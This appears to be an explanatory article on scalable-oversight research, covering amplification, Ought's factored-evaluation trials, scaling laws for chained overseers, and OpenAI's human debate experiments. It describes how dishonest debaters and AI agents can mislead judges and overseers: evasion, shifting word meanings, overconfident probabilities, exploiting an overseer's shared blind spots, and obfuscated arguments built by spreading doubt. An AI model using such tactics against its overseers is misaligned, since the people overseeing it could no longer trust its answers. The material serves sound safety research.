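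Copies of an AI can settle a question by majority vote only if their correct answers match, and open questions have many good answers. Christiano therefore suggested that three copies discuss a question, each propose an action, and then vote on which proposals they approve of. This works if sound copies can recognise a sound proposal. But suppose there are 99 good answers and one bad one, and a copy picks among them at random. If the copies that picked good answers cannot agree with one another, the failure rate stays at 1%. A faulty copy that is much cleverer than the others could also steer their choice.

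The assumption of independence is even more doubtful. Copies of one model have the same weights, so they tend to make the same mistakes. If all three copies always err on the same subquestions, the result after voting is still right only 61% of the time. Even if all copies are wrong together on only one subquestion in a thousand, the chance of getting fifty right can't exceed 0.999⁵⁰, about 95%, however many copies vote. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that shared weights, data and training processes may make the outputs of AI systems more correlated than those of comparable people. It also predicts that AI errors won't resemble human ones, which would make them harder for a human overseer to anticipate.

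Using the overseer's verdict as a reward makes shared errors worse. Christiano observed that an overseer who fails at random 1% of the time changes the expected reward by only about 0.01, which is too little to make a terrible action attractive. But if the overseer always approves the same few bad actions, the agent can learn to choose them, and consulting more copies of that overseer doesn't help because they approve the same actions.

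### Inputs that mislead the person at the start

The first overseer is a person, and people have blind spots of this kind too. They can reach a poor verdict because of trickery, threats, a badly designed screen, or an argument that is more persuasive than it deserves to be. In response, Christiano proposed security amplification, which aims to make harmful inputs harder to find with each round, even if nobody knows what they are.

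The proposed method keeps any one overseer from seeing the whole input. Christiano imagined an overseer whose judgement fails whenever it reads the phrase "not playing solitaire". If each word of a message goes to a different copy of the overseer, one copy receives only "not" and another receives only "playing". Other copies ask them questions and build up the meaning of the sentence from the replies, without any copy reading the dangerous phrase. Similarly, an overseer could evaluate a suspiciously persuasive argument by asking whether each conclusion follows from its premises, without reading the whole argument. A step could still contain a hidden flaw, a problem that became central to research on debate.

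A deeper weakness of the method is that many copies exchanging small messages can together carry out any computation, so an attacker could design an input that works like a computer program. Each copy would handle a harmless fragment while the whole system did what the attacker intended. Splitting the input also removes context needed for good judgement, since a person who sees one word of a request can't tell whether the request is dangerous. Christiano awarded Wei Dai $5,000 in *Prize for probable problems*, a contest for criticisms of this research, for work that included points about why corrigibility (roughly, a willingness to accept correction) is difficult to learn in small pieces.

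Christiano later accepted that splitting up the input could not work on its own, but he still considered the broader approach plausible. Even a successful version would remove only the weaknesses that came from the person, and training each new model can introduce others.

### What happened when people judged in pieces

The research organisation Ought tested whether people who each see a small part of a problem can reach a sound verdict together. At first, participants split up tasks and solved the parts. In March 2019 Ought switched to factored evaluation, in which participants split up the job of judging an answer. One reason, according to Ought's *What we do and why* (2019), was that an agent that can't copy a demonstration exactly needs a measure of better and worse behaviour. Factored evaluation provides that measure as a reward, which also gives the agent an incentive to exploit the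 evaluator.

In the 2019 experiments, a judge had to decide what a music reviewer thought of an album, but could read at most 650 characters. Two experts who had read the whole review offered different answers, and one of them was trying to mislead the judge. The judge could ask up to six questions. Each question produced two more answers, one honest and one malicious, and a new judge had to choose between them in the same way. The experts could argue as they liked but could not falsify quotations.

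Ought reported that it had not yet shown this to work reliably. Even skilled participants misread questions or picked the wrong answer by accident, so several people had to do each piece of work and vote. One question grew into 42 subquestions and 195 assignments for 22 participants, and it was still unanswered after more than two months. Ought then let the two experts agree on a single branch to explore, which saved time and brought the procedure closer to debate.

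In a later, simpler experiment, Ought (2020) collected 49 claims about film reviews by Roger Ebert. An expert who had read the review judged 24 of the claims true and 25 false. The expert supported each claim with smaller claims, and those with quotations. A second expert added quotations that counted against them. Participants then judged single steps without seeing the others, and a claim passed only if every step passed.

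When participants saw only the claim, they did no better than chance. With the full argument split into steps, and with the most favourable rule for combining verdicts, 10 of the 24 true claims passed and one of the 25 false ones did. But Ought chose that rule after seeing the data, and the results depended heavily on it. Under another rule, nine false claims passed. Requiring every step to pass helps keep out false claims, but it also gives a true claim many chances to fail. If judges wrongly reject one sound step in ten, a true claim with four steps fails 34% of the time.

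Ought found that in eight of the nine false claims that passed, judges overlooked that a key piece of evidence was missing. One of these claims was that a reviewer was glad that a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The supporting claims covered the film's politics, its reception and the reviewer's pleasure that it was spreading, but the reviewer was pleased about its artistic treatment of history, not its politics. The second expert could reply only with quotations, so could not say that evidence was missing.

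Other false claims relied on quotations that meant something different in context. One claim described a film's activists as high-school students, and the quotations called them "kids" and "brats". The reviewer meant that they were immature adults, but the clues were scattered through the review. Ought describes the pattern in terms of probabilities: given the quotation q, a false claim S looks likely, but given the whole text t, it does not:

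P(S | q) > 0.6, but P(S | q, t) < 0.1.

A 200-character rebuttal often couldn't convey what a review of about 5,000 characters made clear. An agent rewarded for passing such a test would have an incentive to look for quotations of this kind.

That last step is an inference. Evans, one of the researchers, noted when sharing the results on LessWrong that the experiments involved no machine learning. Ought's staff wrote both the claims and the arguments, and they chose claims that suited short arguments. The experiments show how judges of isolated steps go wrong, but not how often a trained agent would cause those errors.

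### How many overseers should a chain have?

Ought studied a single act of oversight. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated what happens when each trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the next overseer. They used Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. If the overseer has a rating of G in some task and the model trying to defeat it has a rating of H, the overseer wins with a probability of

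1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

With equal ratings, each side wins half the time, and an overseer 400 points behind wins one game in eleven. Engels and colleagues measured how these ratings changed with an AI's general ability, using its Chatbot Arena rating as the measure of ability. In their model, ability makes no difference below some minimum, then improves performance steadily, and stops helping once a player has mastered the task.

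Dividing a large gap in ability into smaller steps makes each contest easier for the overseer, but oversight has to succeed at every step. Suppose that ability helps both sides equally, that an overseer has a 400-point advantage against an equally capable opponent, and that the final model is 400 points more capable than the first overseer. In a single step, the advantage and the gap cancel out, and oversight succeeds 50% of the time. Two steps raise this to 58%, three give 56% and four give 52%. Extra steps help only when the task already favours the overseer. If the overseer has no advantage against an equal, oversight succeeds 9% of the time with one step and 6% with two.

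Engels and colleagues tried four games and used the measured ratings to calculate the best chain for a 400-point gap in general ability.

| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five players identify one hidden enemy | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge picks the correct side after three rounds | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Find a deliberate fault hidden in a program | 10.0% |
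| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping a fictional company | 9.4% |

Debate does much better, but the judge's 51.7% win rate is barely above the 50% expected from guessing. More encouragingly, judges improved with general ability, while debaters hardly did. In Backdoor Code, the more capable models were no better at hiding faults, but they won more often because more of their faulty programs worked as intended.

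Engels and colleagues measured only single contests and used those results to calculate the chances of success for chains of overseers. They multiplied the chances for each step, which assumes that the contests are independent and that each defeated model can be trusted to oversee the next. If a model keeps a fault that its overseer missed, it may miss the same fault in its successor, and the researchers acknowledge that such dependence could make errors grow or shrink. They also prompted the models to deceive instead of training them to, partly because many of the models were proprietary and outsiders could not fine-tune them. The estimates therefore leave out whatever a model would learn by training against its overseer.

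## Which tricks did dishonest debaters use against human judges?

In 2019 and 2020, researchers at OpenAI tested debate with people in every role. One person argued for the right answer to a question, another argued for a wrong one, and a judge who knew less than both debaters picked the winner. If people could win by deception, models trained to win would probably learn to deceive too. When the dishonest side found a trick that worked, the researchers looked for a rule that would stop it.

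### How the experiments worked

In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues compare the problem to hiring a physicist and paying for answers that look good to a layperson, which encourages lazy and wrong answers. In their first debates, the two sides took turns writing whatever they liked, up to 350 characters at a time. The team planned to show the transcripts to many workers on Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small online tasks for pay, and compare their accuracy with that of judges who had read either nothing or a single explanation that might be right or wrong. The workers rushed, so the team switched to smart, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on a debate. Even these judges did not reliably find the right answer.

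The team then stopped looking for small statistical gains and aimed for judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time, within ten minutes. In theory, honesty has a systematic advantage in debate, so if judges had done only slightly better than guessing, that would have meant something was wrong with the rules.

Most of the questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of puzzles that take careful thought but little mathematics. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. (The level stays the same, because the cube displaces its own weight of water, the air weighs almost nothing, and the melted ice fills exactly the displaced space.) Attentive judges often get such questions wrong, while the debaters can be sure of the answer. The team had also tried questions about a text that the judge could see only in short quotations,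 but preferred physics because the judge has to deal with unfamiliar concepts as well as missing facts. A question about slinkies, a coiled-spring toy, caused trouble because videos showed the right answer but nobody on the team could explain it.

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, December 2020) describes a short screening test for judges. Candidates had to get all five critical-reasoning questions right and at least one easy physics question wrong, which kept out people who might have solved the puzzle without a debate. Another person, who did not see the debate or the answer, settled disputes about what a puzzle's wording meant.

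The team did most of the testing itself. In *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol* (August 2020), Barnes invited outsiders who were "very good at argumentation and deception" to play the dishonest side against trained honest debaters. The plan was to start with a few people, fix any holes in the procedure, and then bring in more people or offer prizes for dishonest wins.

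None of these accounts includes win rates, and in a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, Barnes said that "experiments" was "a slightly strong word" for the work. Showing that a set of rules is faulty doesn't take a large trial, since one dishonest strategy that keeps winning is enough. The lack of a large trial matters more for the counter-rules, because a model that practises on millions of debates might succeed at cheating even if a few people tried and failed.

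### Changing the subject

In free-text debates, the dishonest side could often avoid defeat by not answering questions. In one debate about an iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice's density varied from place to place. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand what "varying" meant and added a new question. Judges lost track of which objections the debaters had answered, and both sides ended up repeating their most persuasive points.

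Judges would not necessarily have done better by paying closer attention. Barnes explained to Filan that if two physicists each accuse the other of a mistake, a layperson can't tell which accusation to pursue. The debaters do know which one to pursue, and the team wanted rules that used their knowledge.

Rounds replaced free text in the debates. Both debaters simultaneously write an argument of two to four claims, totaling at most 250 characters, and then object to parts of each other's argument. The debater who made a claim can either concede an objection, which then becomes part of the argument, or challenge it. One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round, and the winner of the last round wins the debate. As a precaution, the team let the dishonest debater choose which challenged objection to pursue. This should do no harm if the honest debater has conceded every fair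 objection, because the honest debater can then win any remaining dispute.

Having both debaters write at the same time also prevents the dishonest one from deciding how the debate is framed. Before this change, a dishonest debater could break a problem down in a misleading way, and honest debaters seemed to do worse when they had to spend the debate attacking that breakdown than when they could present their own argument.

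### True claims that add up to a wrong answer

A dishonest debater can mislead a judge using only true claims. On the ice-cube question, for example, the debater could point out that the air bubble takes up space below the waterline, and that the air escapes when the ice melts. Both claims are true, but together they wrongly suggest that the water level falls. The level stays the same because a cube with a bubble floats higher than a solid cube of the same size, and the melted ice exactly fills the space that the cube took up under water. If the rules allow challenges only to individual claims, the honest debater has no false claim to challenge.

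Barnes and Christiano therefore added to every round the question of which answer is better, given everything both sides have said in that round. The honest debater can make that question the subject of the next round and explain why the claims don't support the conclusion. The same rule would have let the second expert in Ought's film-review experiment point out missing evidence.

The question asks for the better answer, not the true one, because some claims are hard to call true or false. The standard example in philosophy is "the king of France is bald", said when France has no king. Asking for the better answer also lets an honest debater say "probably" and beat an overconfident opponent.

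### Words that change their meaning

Suppose a dishonest debater claims that there are five prime numbers up to 10, when there are four. The debater argues that there are three up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10". If "between" includes 5, the second count is right (5 and 7), but the argument counts 5 twice. If it excludes 5, the ranges don't overlap, but the second count is wrong (only 7). The debater can wait to see which part the opponent attacks, then choose the meaning that makes that part correct.

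In a real debate about an iceberg containing a large air bubble, the dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so water spills over the edge of the tub.

| Meaning of "the iceberg" | "Its displacement increases" | "So the water spills over" |
|---|---|---|
| Only the ice | True | Does not follow |
| The ice and the air inside it | False | Would follow |

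The honest debater could try to explain the switch, but 250 characters were not reliably enough to make it clear to a judge who found displacement confusing. The judge couldn't penalize every ambiguous statement, because the character limit forced the honest debater to be ambiguous too.

Barnes first considered making the debaters write down in advance every claim they might need, but a debate could go in far too many directions. The solution, which the team called cross-examination, came from a conversation with Chelsea Voss. Each time a model makes a statement, the system saves a copy of the model. The opponent can later ask that copy a question of up to 200 characters, such as whether "the iceberg" includes the air, and the copy answers within the same limit. The judge sees the exchange only if the opponent quotes it.

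The copy doesn't know what happened after the statement, so it can't tell which part of the argument the opponent wants to attack. Whichever meaning it commits to, one part of the argument fails. If it answers "only the ice", the honest debater attacks the step from displacement to spilling. If it answers "the ice and the air", the honest debater attacks the claim that the displacement increases.

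Answering at random doesn't help the dishonest debater. The opponent may ask the same question about ten times, and a copy that picks between two answers by coin toss has only a 0.2% chance (2 × 0.5¹⁰) of giving the same answer ten times in a row. Otherwise, the honest debater can show the judge two contradictory answers. If the copy prefers one meaning, the honest debater will almost certainly get that answer at least once and can quote it if the dishonest debater later switches to the other meaning.

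The copy could also refuse to answer clearly. Barnes and colleagues hoped that the honest debater could then rephrase the question and, if necessary, show the refusal to the judge, since no debater should win with a claim they won't explain. But they thought a mix of evasion and inconsistency might still get around the rule.

A dishonest debater can also cross-examine an honest one and choose which of the ten or so answers to show the judge. If the honest model misspeaks 5% of the time, at least one of ten answers will contain a slip in about 40% of cases (1 − 0.95¹⁰). A judge who sees only the slip may mistake it for a lie.

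Human debaters can't be copied, so the team needed substitutes for copies. One was to go back whenever a debater gave an answer the opponent had not expected, settle the meaning and replay the debate from there. This requires good faith even from the debater whose job is to deceive. The team also proposed debating in pairs, with one partner waiting outside. A debater who suspected a change of meaning could have the opponent's partner answer the same question knowing only the earlier part of the debate. The challenger's own partner then guessed which answer came from the person outside, and a correct guess won the debate. A reader pointed out that a blind guess is right half the time, so a team that expected to lose should issue a challenge whether or not anyone had cheated. In the December 2020 version, the partner simply answers the question in the debater's place, which gives debaters a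 reason to leave clear notes about what they mean.

### Why questioning a copy extends the reach of debate

In theory, cross-examination extends the class of problems debate can solve from PSPACE to NEXP, which contains PSPACE and which most experts believe is larger. Every "yes" answer to a NEXP problem has a proof that a computer can check in exponential time, so the proof may be exponentially long.

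Ordinary debate can get stuck, for example, on a computation of 2ⁿ steps that uses more memory than the judge could ever read. A dishonest debater gives a false result and describes the memory at the start, halfway through and at the end. If these descriptions were exact, the honest debater could keep challenging the half that contains an error until only one step was left, as in the prime-counting example. But the descriptions have to be short, so they are vague. The dishonest debater can interpret the halfway description one way to defend the first half and another way to defend the second, as with the iceberg.

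With cross-examination, the honest debater can ask a saved copy of the opponent for any single bit of the memory at any step. The copy doesn't know which half is in dispute, so it must either have a fixed value in mind or risk contradicting itself. The honest debater can therefore argue as if the opponent had written out the entire computation as an exponentially long proof. The final dispute is about one step, which involves only a few bits. If the dishonest debater changes one of these bits to make the step look right, the honest debater asks the copy saved at the start of the debate for the same bit and shows the judge that the two answers differ.

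Like the PSPACE result, this one assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. It also assumes that each knows what the other knows, which the team hoped to approximate by using the same model for both. Without unlimited computing power, a dishonest debater can still win with an argument whose flaw neither side can find, which was the only trick the team had no rule against.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) uses "cross-examination" in a different sense, for a debate in which one side writes out a whole computation, the other points to a single wrong step, and the judge checks only that step. If the computation consists of m simple logical operations, the judge has to read at most log₂ m + 3 bits, which is 23 bits for a million operations. However, one debater has to write out the entire computation, and the OpenAI version does not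 require this.

### Repetition and false confidence

Some tricks exploited the rules. If a debater is picked at random to choose the subject of the next round, a dishonest debater can raise the same question at every opportunity, so the debate never reaches a claim simple enough for the judge to evaluate. A draw is almost as good as a win for the dishonest side, because a method that usually ends in a draw is useless for training.

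Barnes and Christiano therefore made debaters give up a small part of their score to choose the next subject. The debate ends if neither is willing, and if both are, one is picked at random to choose. Suppose a win is worth 1 point and each choice takes away 0.05. An honest debater who needs six choices to reach the opponent's error loses 0.3 points but gains 1 by winning. A dishonest debater can also keep choosing, but finds no error in an honest argument and never recovers the lost points. The deduction has to be small, however. At 0.05 per choice, an honest debater who needs more than twenty choices to expose an error loses more points than the win is worth.

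Dishonest debaters could also win by overstating probabilities. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true. The honest debater says 98%, the dishonest one says 99.99%, and whoever gave the actual outcome the higher probability wins. The dishonest debater then wins 98% of the time. Training on wins would teach both debaters to exaggerate.

The remedy is a proper scoring rule, which gives forecasters their best average score when they report the true probability. Barnes and Christiano chose a logarithmic rule, in which the dishonest debater's score is the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities the two debaters gave to the actual outcome.

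| Outcome | How often | Dishonest debater's score |
|---|---|---|
| The claim is true | 98% | ln(0.9999 / 0.98) ≈ +0.02 |
| The claim is false | 2% | ln(0.0001 / 0.02) ≈ −5.30 |

The average is 0.98 × 0.0201 − 0.02 × 5.298, or about −0.086. The dishonest debater still gains on 98 claims out of 100, but the losses on the other two are much larger than those gains combined.

This works as long as somebody can tell which claims were true. In debate training, the judge decides that. If judges regularly accept a certain kind of false claim, predicting that they will accept it earns the best average score.

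A related rule covers claims that depend on each other. An honest debater may know that A and B can't both be true but not know which is false. If the debater gives each a 50% chance and the judge treats them as independent, the judge will infer a 25% chance that both are true. Debaters therefore state each probability on the assumption that the opponent's earlier answers are correct. The honest debater can then say that A has a 50% chance of being true and that B has no chance if A is true.

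### Will the judge follow the rules, and will training find honesty?

All these rules assume that judges follow their instructions, and Barnes said that the team had simply taken this for granted. *Optimal play in human-judged Debate usually won't answer your question* argues that a person judging one narrow question also cares about many other things, and that a debater's best strategy may be to appeal to those. Barnes gave Filan a crude example, in which a debater tells judges that they will suffer horribly unless they choose its answer. Such appeals are harder to rule out when judges are asked which answer is "better", because the consequences of choosing an answer can be part of what makes it better.

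Cross-examination may also make training unstable. A dishonest debater benefits from being unpredictable to its opponent but consistent with its own saved copies, even though all of them are the same model. Barnes and colleagues compared this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of identical players, in which teammates must make the same move but can't agree on it in secret. They suspected that the game has no equilibrium. If so, the original hope that debaters would be honest in equilibrium is of little use for predicting what training would produce.

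Even if honesty is the best strategy, debaters have to learn it while both still argue badly. In *How should AI debate be judged?*, abramdemski (2020) objects that the most natural instruction for judges, to choose whichever answer seems more likely to be true, gives beginners little to learn from. When both sides are unreliable, catching one in a lie hardly shows that the other is right, so the judge has little reason to reward the catch. Late in training, a judge who has learned to trust the debater who answers first may ignore good objections from the other.

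A rule that the first debater caught in a falsehood loses doesn't solve this. A debater asked for the sum of a long list of numbers could answer "92" and refuse to break it down. The judge can't check the total, and breaking it down would only give the opponent claims to attack. Christiano replied that the judge should assume each side could have defended its unchallenged claims in the time remaining, and that a debater who gives reasons should beat one who gives none. He acknowledged that this assumption fails at the start of training. Vanessa Kosoy suggested training the debaters on human debates first, so that they wouldn't start from nothing.

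Barnes and colleagues had a similar worry about their own rule that judges should assume at least one debater was completely honest. A judge following this rule might reliably favor a completely honest debater over a deceptive one, yet fail to favor a debater who tells two lies over one who tells three. Training improves a model in small steps, so the model might never become completely honest if judges don't reward it for lying less.

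Whether these tricks work depends on how often lies get caught. Suppose that a debater loses if even one lie is exposed, and that the opponent has the same independent chance of exposing each lie.

| Chance of exposing each lie | Three lies escape | Two lies escape | One lie escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 94% | 96% | 98% |
| 30% | 34% | 49% | 70% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A moderately good opponent gives a debater a clear incentive to lie less. A very weak opponent gives hardly any, and a perfect one gives none unless the debater stops lying entirely. A reader of the write-up similarly argued that the more blatant liar tends to be caught first, but added that this works only if judges punish lies about side issues. Otherwise, a debater who is about to be caught can argue that the point doesn't matter.

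*Debate Minus Factored Cognition* proposes scoring every turn instead of only the result. A debater gains one point for a rebuttal that seems decisive and loses two if the opponent then rebuts it. A false rebuttal that the opponent exposes therefore leaves the debater one point worse off, so a debater can improve its score by dropping one bad argument at a time. But the judge scores each rebuttal as if nobody will refute it, so a false one keeps its point if the opponent can't find the mistake.

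## How can a debater win with a flaw that nobody can find?

With most of the tricks in OpenAI's experiments, the honest debater knew what was wrong but could not get it across to the judge. The one trick that Barnes and Christiano could not stop is what they call an obfuscated argument. The dishonest debater gives a long argument for a false conclusion, and neither the debaters nor the judge know where its fatal mistake is.

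A debater doesn't need a cunning plan to produce a flaw that nobody can find. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) gives the example of a programmer who puts all the logic for a task into one giant Python function. The code is probably full of bugs, but both a reviewer and the programmer would struggle to say where they are.

### Why the judge can't just reject such arguments

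An obfuscated argument is too long to check completely, and so few of its steps are false that a judge who checks steps at random will probably find nothing wrong. Both debaters may be sure that the conclusion is false, perhaps because they know a better argument for the opposite answer. But the honest debater can say only that any particular step has a small chance of being wrong.

A judge who rejected every long argument that nobody has fully checked would also reject some honest ones. An honest argument can reach a true conclusion through so many steps that nobody can search them all, and a single error would sink it. The dishonest debater can then say there must be a mistake somewhere but they can't locate it. An honest debater facing a flawed argument of that length says the same thing, so the judge hears the same dispute in both cases.

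The honest debater could still win by convincing the judge that the opponent would have found a mistake if there were one. Sometimes that isn't true, and sometimes the honest debater doesn't know whether it is. It can also be true for reasons that are hard to explain, such as a feeling from having solved many similar problems.

Barnes returned to this point in 2025, in a comment on the post by Brown-Cohen and Irving. A judge can avoid accepting false conclusions by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but then honest arguments of the same kind lose too. Training with this strict judge penalizes those honest arguments, while a more lenient judge would reward obfuscated ones.

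All this assumes that the dishonest debater doesn't know where the mistake is either. When a reader asked what happens if it does, Irving replied that two copies of the same model, or two similar models, should not be able to hide things from each other, especially if one can see the other's reasoning. This no longer holds if the dishonest debater is a stronger model, which may be able to steer the debate in ways its opponent can't answer.

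### A number that nobody has factored

The standard illustration uses RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. The debate is about whether it has any prime factors other than itself. Fast tests can show that a number is composite (not prime) without finding its factors. The honest debater runs such a test and gives a two-step proof that it works. The first step shows that a certain lemma is true, and the second shows that if the lemma is true, the test is always right when it calls a number composite.

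The dishonest debater picks a number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. If both claims were true, RSA-2048 would be prime. The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false, but not which, because the dishonest debater chose X to make the two claims about equally doubtful.

Anyone who could always name a false half could factor RSA-2048. They would keep splitting the half they named, and after about a thousand splits they would be left with a single number that divides RSA-2048. An honest debater who has to guess has less than a one in 10³⁰⁰ chance of landing on a factor. If they miss, they end up at a number that doesn't divide it, and the judge finds that the dishonest debater's last claim was true.

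The dishonest debater can also claim that one of the two steps in the honest proof must be wrong. If the judge looks further into either argument, every step that anyone checks turns out to be true, unless someone happens to find a factor, which is extremely unlikely.

The original question was easy for both debaters, but the dishonest one made it hard through its choice of subquestions. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) define the general problem in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. A debater splits an easy question into parts and answers them so that only one answer is wrong, but finding it would take more computation than either debater can do.

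The example works only as long as factoring is hard. According to the monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* (2026), nobody had publicly factored RSA-2048 by December 1, 2026, and the record was an 896-bit number, set in September. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that 2,048-bit keys remain secure. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) describes rumours of unpublished AI breakthroughs that would threaten encryption. If the honest debater learned to factor such numbers, it could win by naming a factor, and the dishonest debater would need a different hard problem.

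Barnes and Christiano did not think this particular case would trouble a real debate. The honest debater could explain to the judge that checking the proof of a primality test is much easier than factoring a huge number. A competent opponent would probably find any mistake in the proof, so the lack of an objection is evidence for the proof, while the lack of a known factor counts for almost nothing. Judges could learn to refuse arguments that turn an easy question into a factoring problem. The judge could probably also check every step of the honest proof, because proofs of this sort are fairly short.

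This solution is less reliable when the honest argument is itself difficult. Mathematicians have believed some incorrect proofs for years, so failing to find a mistake is sometimes weak evidence that there is none.

### Trees of physics claims

In the physics debates, the two kinds of argument looked much more alike. Barnes and Christiano published obfuscated arguments about an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. As far as they could tell, they could construct one for every physics question they were studying.

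Barnes and Christiano drew each argument as a tree. The wrong answer, for example "It speeds up", is at the top. The level below has subquestions with the dishonest side's answers, which together are supposed to imply the answer above. Each of those answers rests on further subquestions. The argument fails if some answer doesn't follow from the ones below it, or if a dishonest answer is obviously worse than the honest alternative. Barnes and Christiano saw no easy way to find the failure except checking every node. At the early branches, it was unclear which half of the tree contained it.

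A reader noticed that the honest debater in the ball puzzle had used probabilities to express equal doubt about each part of the argument, as someone would who knew only that the conclusion was false. Knowing the right answer had not helped the debater locate the mistake.

The honest arguments were not much tidier. One honest argument tree had around 30 nodes, and less than half of it had been expanded. At the bottom of the tree, the two sides' largest disagreement was over whether a probability was about 100% or 96%, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side. Barnes and Christiano thought this was unreasonable to expect. An honest argument about icebergs had more than 20 nodes, but only one branch had reached a claim simple enough to judge. The honest debater would probably have lost on one of those nodes because they had no suitable quotation from Wikipedia,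 and would have had to go back and rebuild that part of the argument.

An honest argument, like an obfuscated one, can be long and quite unlike the way the debater reached a belief. Experts often reach the right answer through shortcuts that a layperson has no reason to trust, and in a debate they have to justify those shortcuts or do without them. A judge therefore can't reliably spot an obfuscated argument by checking whether it reflects the debater's own thinking.

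### A recipe for spreading the doubt

Barnes and Christiano describe a general method for constructing these arguments. The debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. The subclaim must sound like something an honest debater would say and be substantial enough to support the answer. The debater then argues that the subclaim is true and that it implies the answer, and defends each of these claims in the same way.

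Suppose a debater has to defend the false claim that a bridge can carry a 40-tonne truck. The debater argues that the force on the most heavily loaded bolt stays below 90 kilonewtons, and that the bridge will hold if it does. The opponent knows that the bridge will fail, because others of the same design have failed, but has never calculated the force on the bolts. The first claim is false if the force is above 90, and the second is false if it is below. If the opponent thinks these two cases are equally likely, both claims look equally suspicious.

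The same problem can be shown in formal logic. Let X be the false claim, and let C be any statement that neither debater can settle. The dishonest debater replaces X with two statements, "C implies X" and "(C implies X) implies X". If both are true, X follows. An implication is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false, which gives the following table.

| X | C | C implies X | (C implies X) implies X |
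|---|---|---|---|
| False | True | False | True |
| False | False | True | False |
| True | True | True | True |
| True | False | True | True |

Both statements are true if X is true, but if X is false, exactly one of them is false, and only someone who knows whether C is true can tell which. The debater can split each statement again with a new C, and each round doubles the number of statements without adding a false one. If X is false, ten rounds produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 statements, of which exactly one is false.

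A judge who checks 20 of the 1,024 statements at random has about a 2% chance of finding the false one. Letting the honest debater choose where to look doesn't help, because reaching the false statement takes ten correct guesses in a row, also a 1 in 1,024 chance. An honest argument with the same structure has 1,024 true statements, so it passes every check. If the judge initially considered the two kinds of argument equally likely, 20 successful checks should raise the probability that the argument is honest only from 50% to 50.5%. The judge would have to check 922 statements for a 90% chance of finding the false one. If the verdict after 20 checks were the reward, the obfuscated argument would earn it 98% of the time and the honest one every time, so the training signal favoring honesty would be very weak.

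The logic example shows that doubt can be spread very thinly, but not that a debater can do this with claims a judge could check one at a time. A real debate is supposed to end in claims simple enough to judge. The example's statements instead get longer with every split, and to check one, the judge would have to know whether the various Cs are true, which by assumption nobody does.

### Arguments that can survive a few mistakes

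Whether a long argument can be trusted depends on how many of its steps must be false before the conclusion fails. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, give the example of a claim that counts as true if most of the published papers on a subject are correct and support it.

Suppose a debater says that 66 of 99 papers are sound and support the claim. If the claim is false, at most 49 meet that description, so the debater must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Sixteen random checks would find one of those errors about 99% of the time. But if the debater says that only 50 papers support the claim, a single bad one is enough to overturn the majority. Sixteen checks would then find it only 32% of the time, and the opponent would have to check all 50 to be sure.

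So an honest debater does better with several independent lines of evidence than with an argument that fails if any one step is wrong. In her 2025 comments, Barnes thought it plausible that the honest debaters in her experiments had used the wrong tactics and could have built sturdier arguments of this kind. If so, the physics trees make the problem look worse than it is. But some questions may not have such an argument, since a mathematical proof, for example, usually needs every step.

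### What limited computing power costs

The theorems that assume unlimited computing power promised far more than debate can deliver without it.

| Debaters | Problems that debate can settle | What the class contains |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited computing power | PSPACE | Problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes |
| Unlimited computing power, with cross-examination | NEXP | Problems whose "yes" answers have proofs that may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check |
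| Polynomial time | MA | Problems whose "yes" answers have proofs of polynomial length, which a judge can check in polynomial time with the help of random choices and a small risk of error |

A debater with unlimited computing power can always tell which half of a flawed argument is false, because it can work out everything in both halves. Without that power, according to Barnes and Christiano, people can essentially trust only conclusions they could verify if they had the debaters' computing power. Debate would still help with arguments too long for an unaided person to check, but these arguments might have to be short compared with the computation used in training.

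Nobody expected real debaters to have unlimited computing power. Researchers hoped that a model might understand a problem in some compact way, even if explaining it fully to a person would take an exponentially long argument. The debaters would then spell out only the parts the judge needed to see. This works if their compact understanding lets them identify those parts, but a dishonest debater can choose an argument for which it doesn't.

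The gap between an AI's computation and a version that people can follow doesn't have to be exponential to cause trouble. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) considers AI systems that have learned efficient shortcuts from huge amounts of data. If the version that people can follow takes the square of the number of steps, a million steps become a trillion, too many for the AI to write out. The debaters can't reliably avoid this by expanding only the disputed step, then only the disputed part of that step, because a dishonest debater can fill the argument with questions that neither side can answer and give the wrong answer to just one of them. The opponent then has to go through all of them.

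### The same problem in amplification

Amplification has the same weakness, even though it has no dishonest debater. Its equivalent of an obfuscated argument is a decomposition that includes questions the model doesn't know how to answer.

Suppose an overseer wants to know whether RSA-2048 is prime, divides the possible factors into 1,024 ranges, and asks one helper about each range. No helper can factor the number, so each makes its best guess, that its range contains no factor. Almost all the guesses are right. The overseer combines them and wrongly concludes that the number is prime, and the next model learns that answer. Asking several copies of the helper about each range and taking a majority vote would not help, because every copy would make the same guess.

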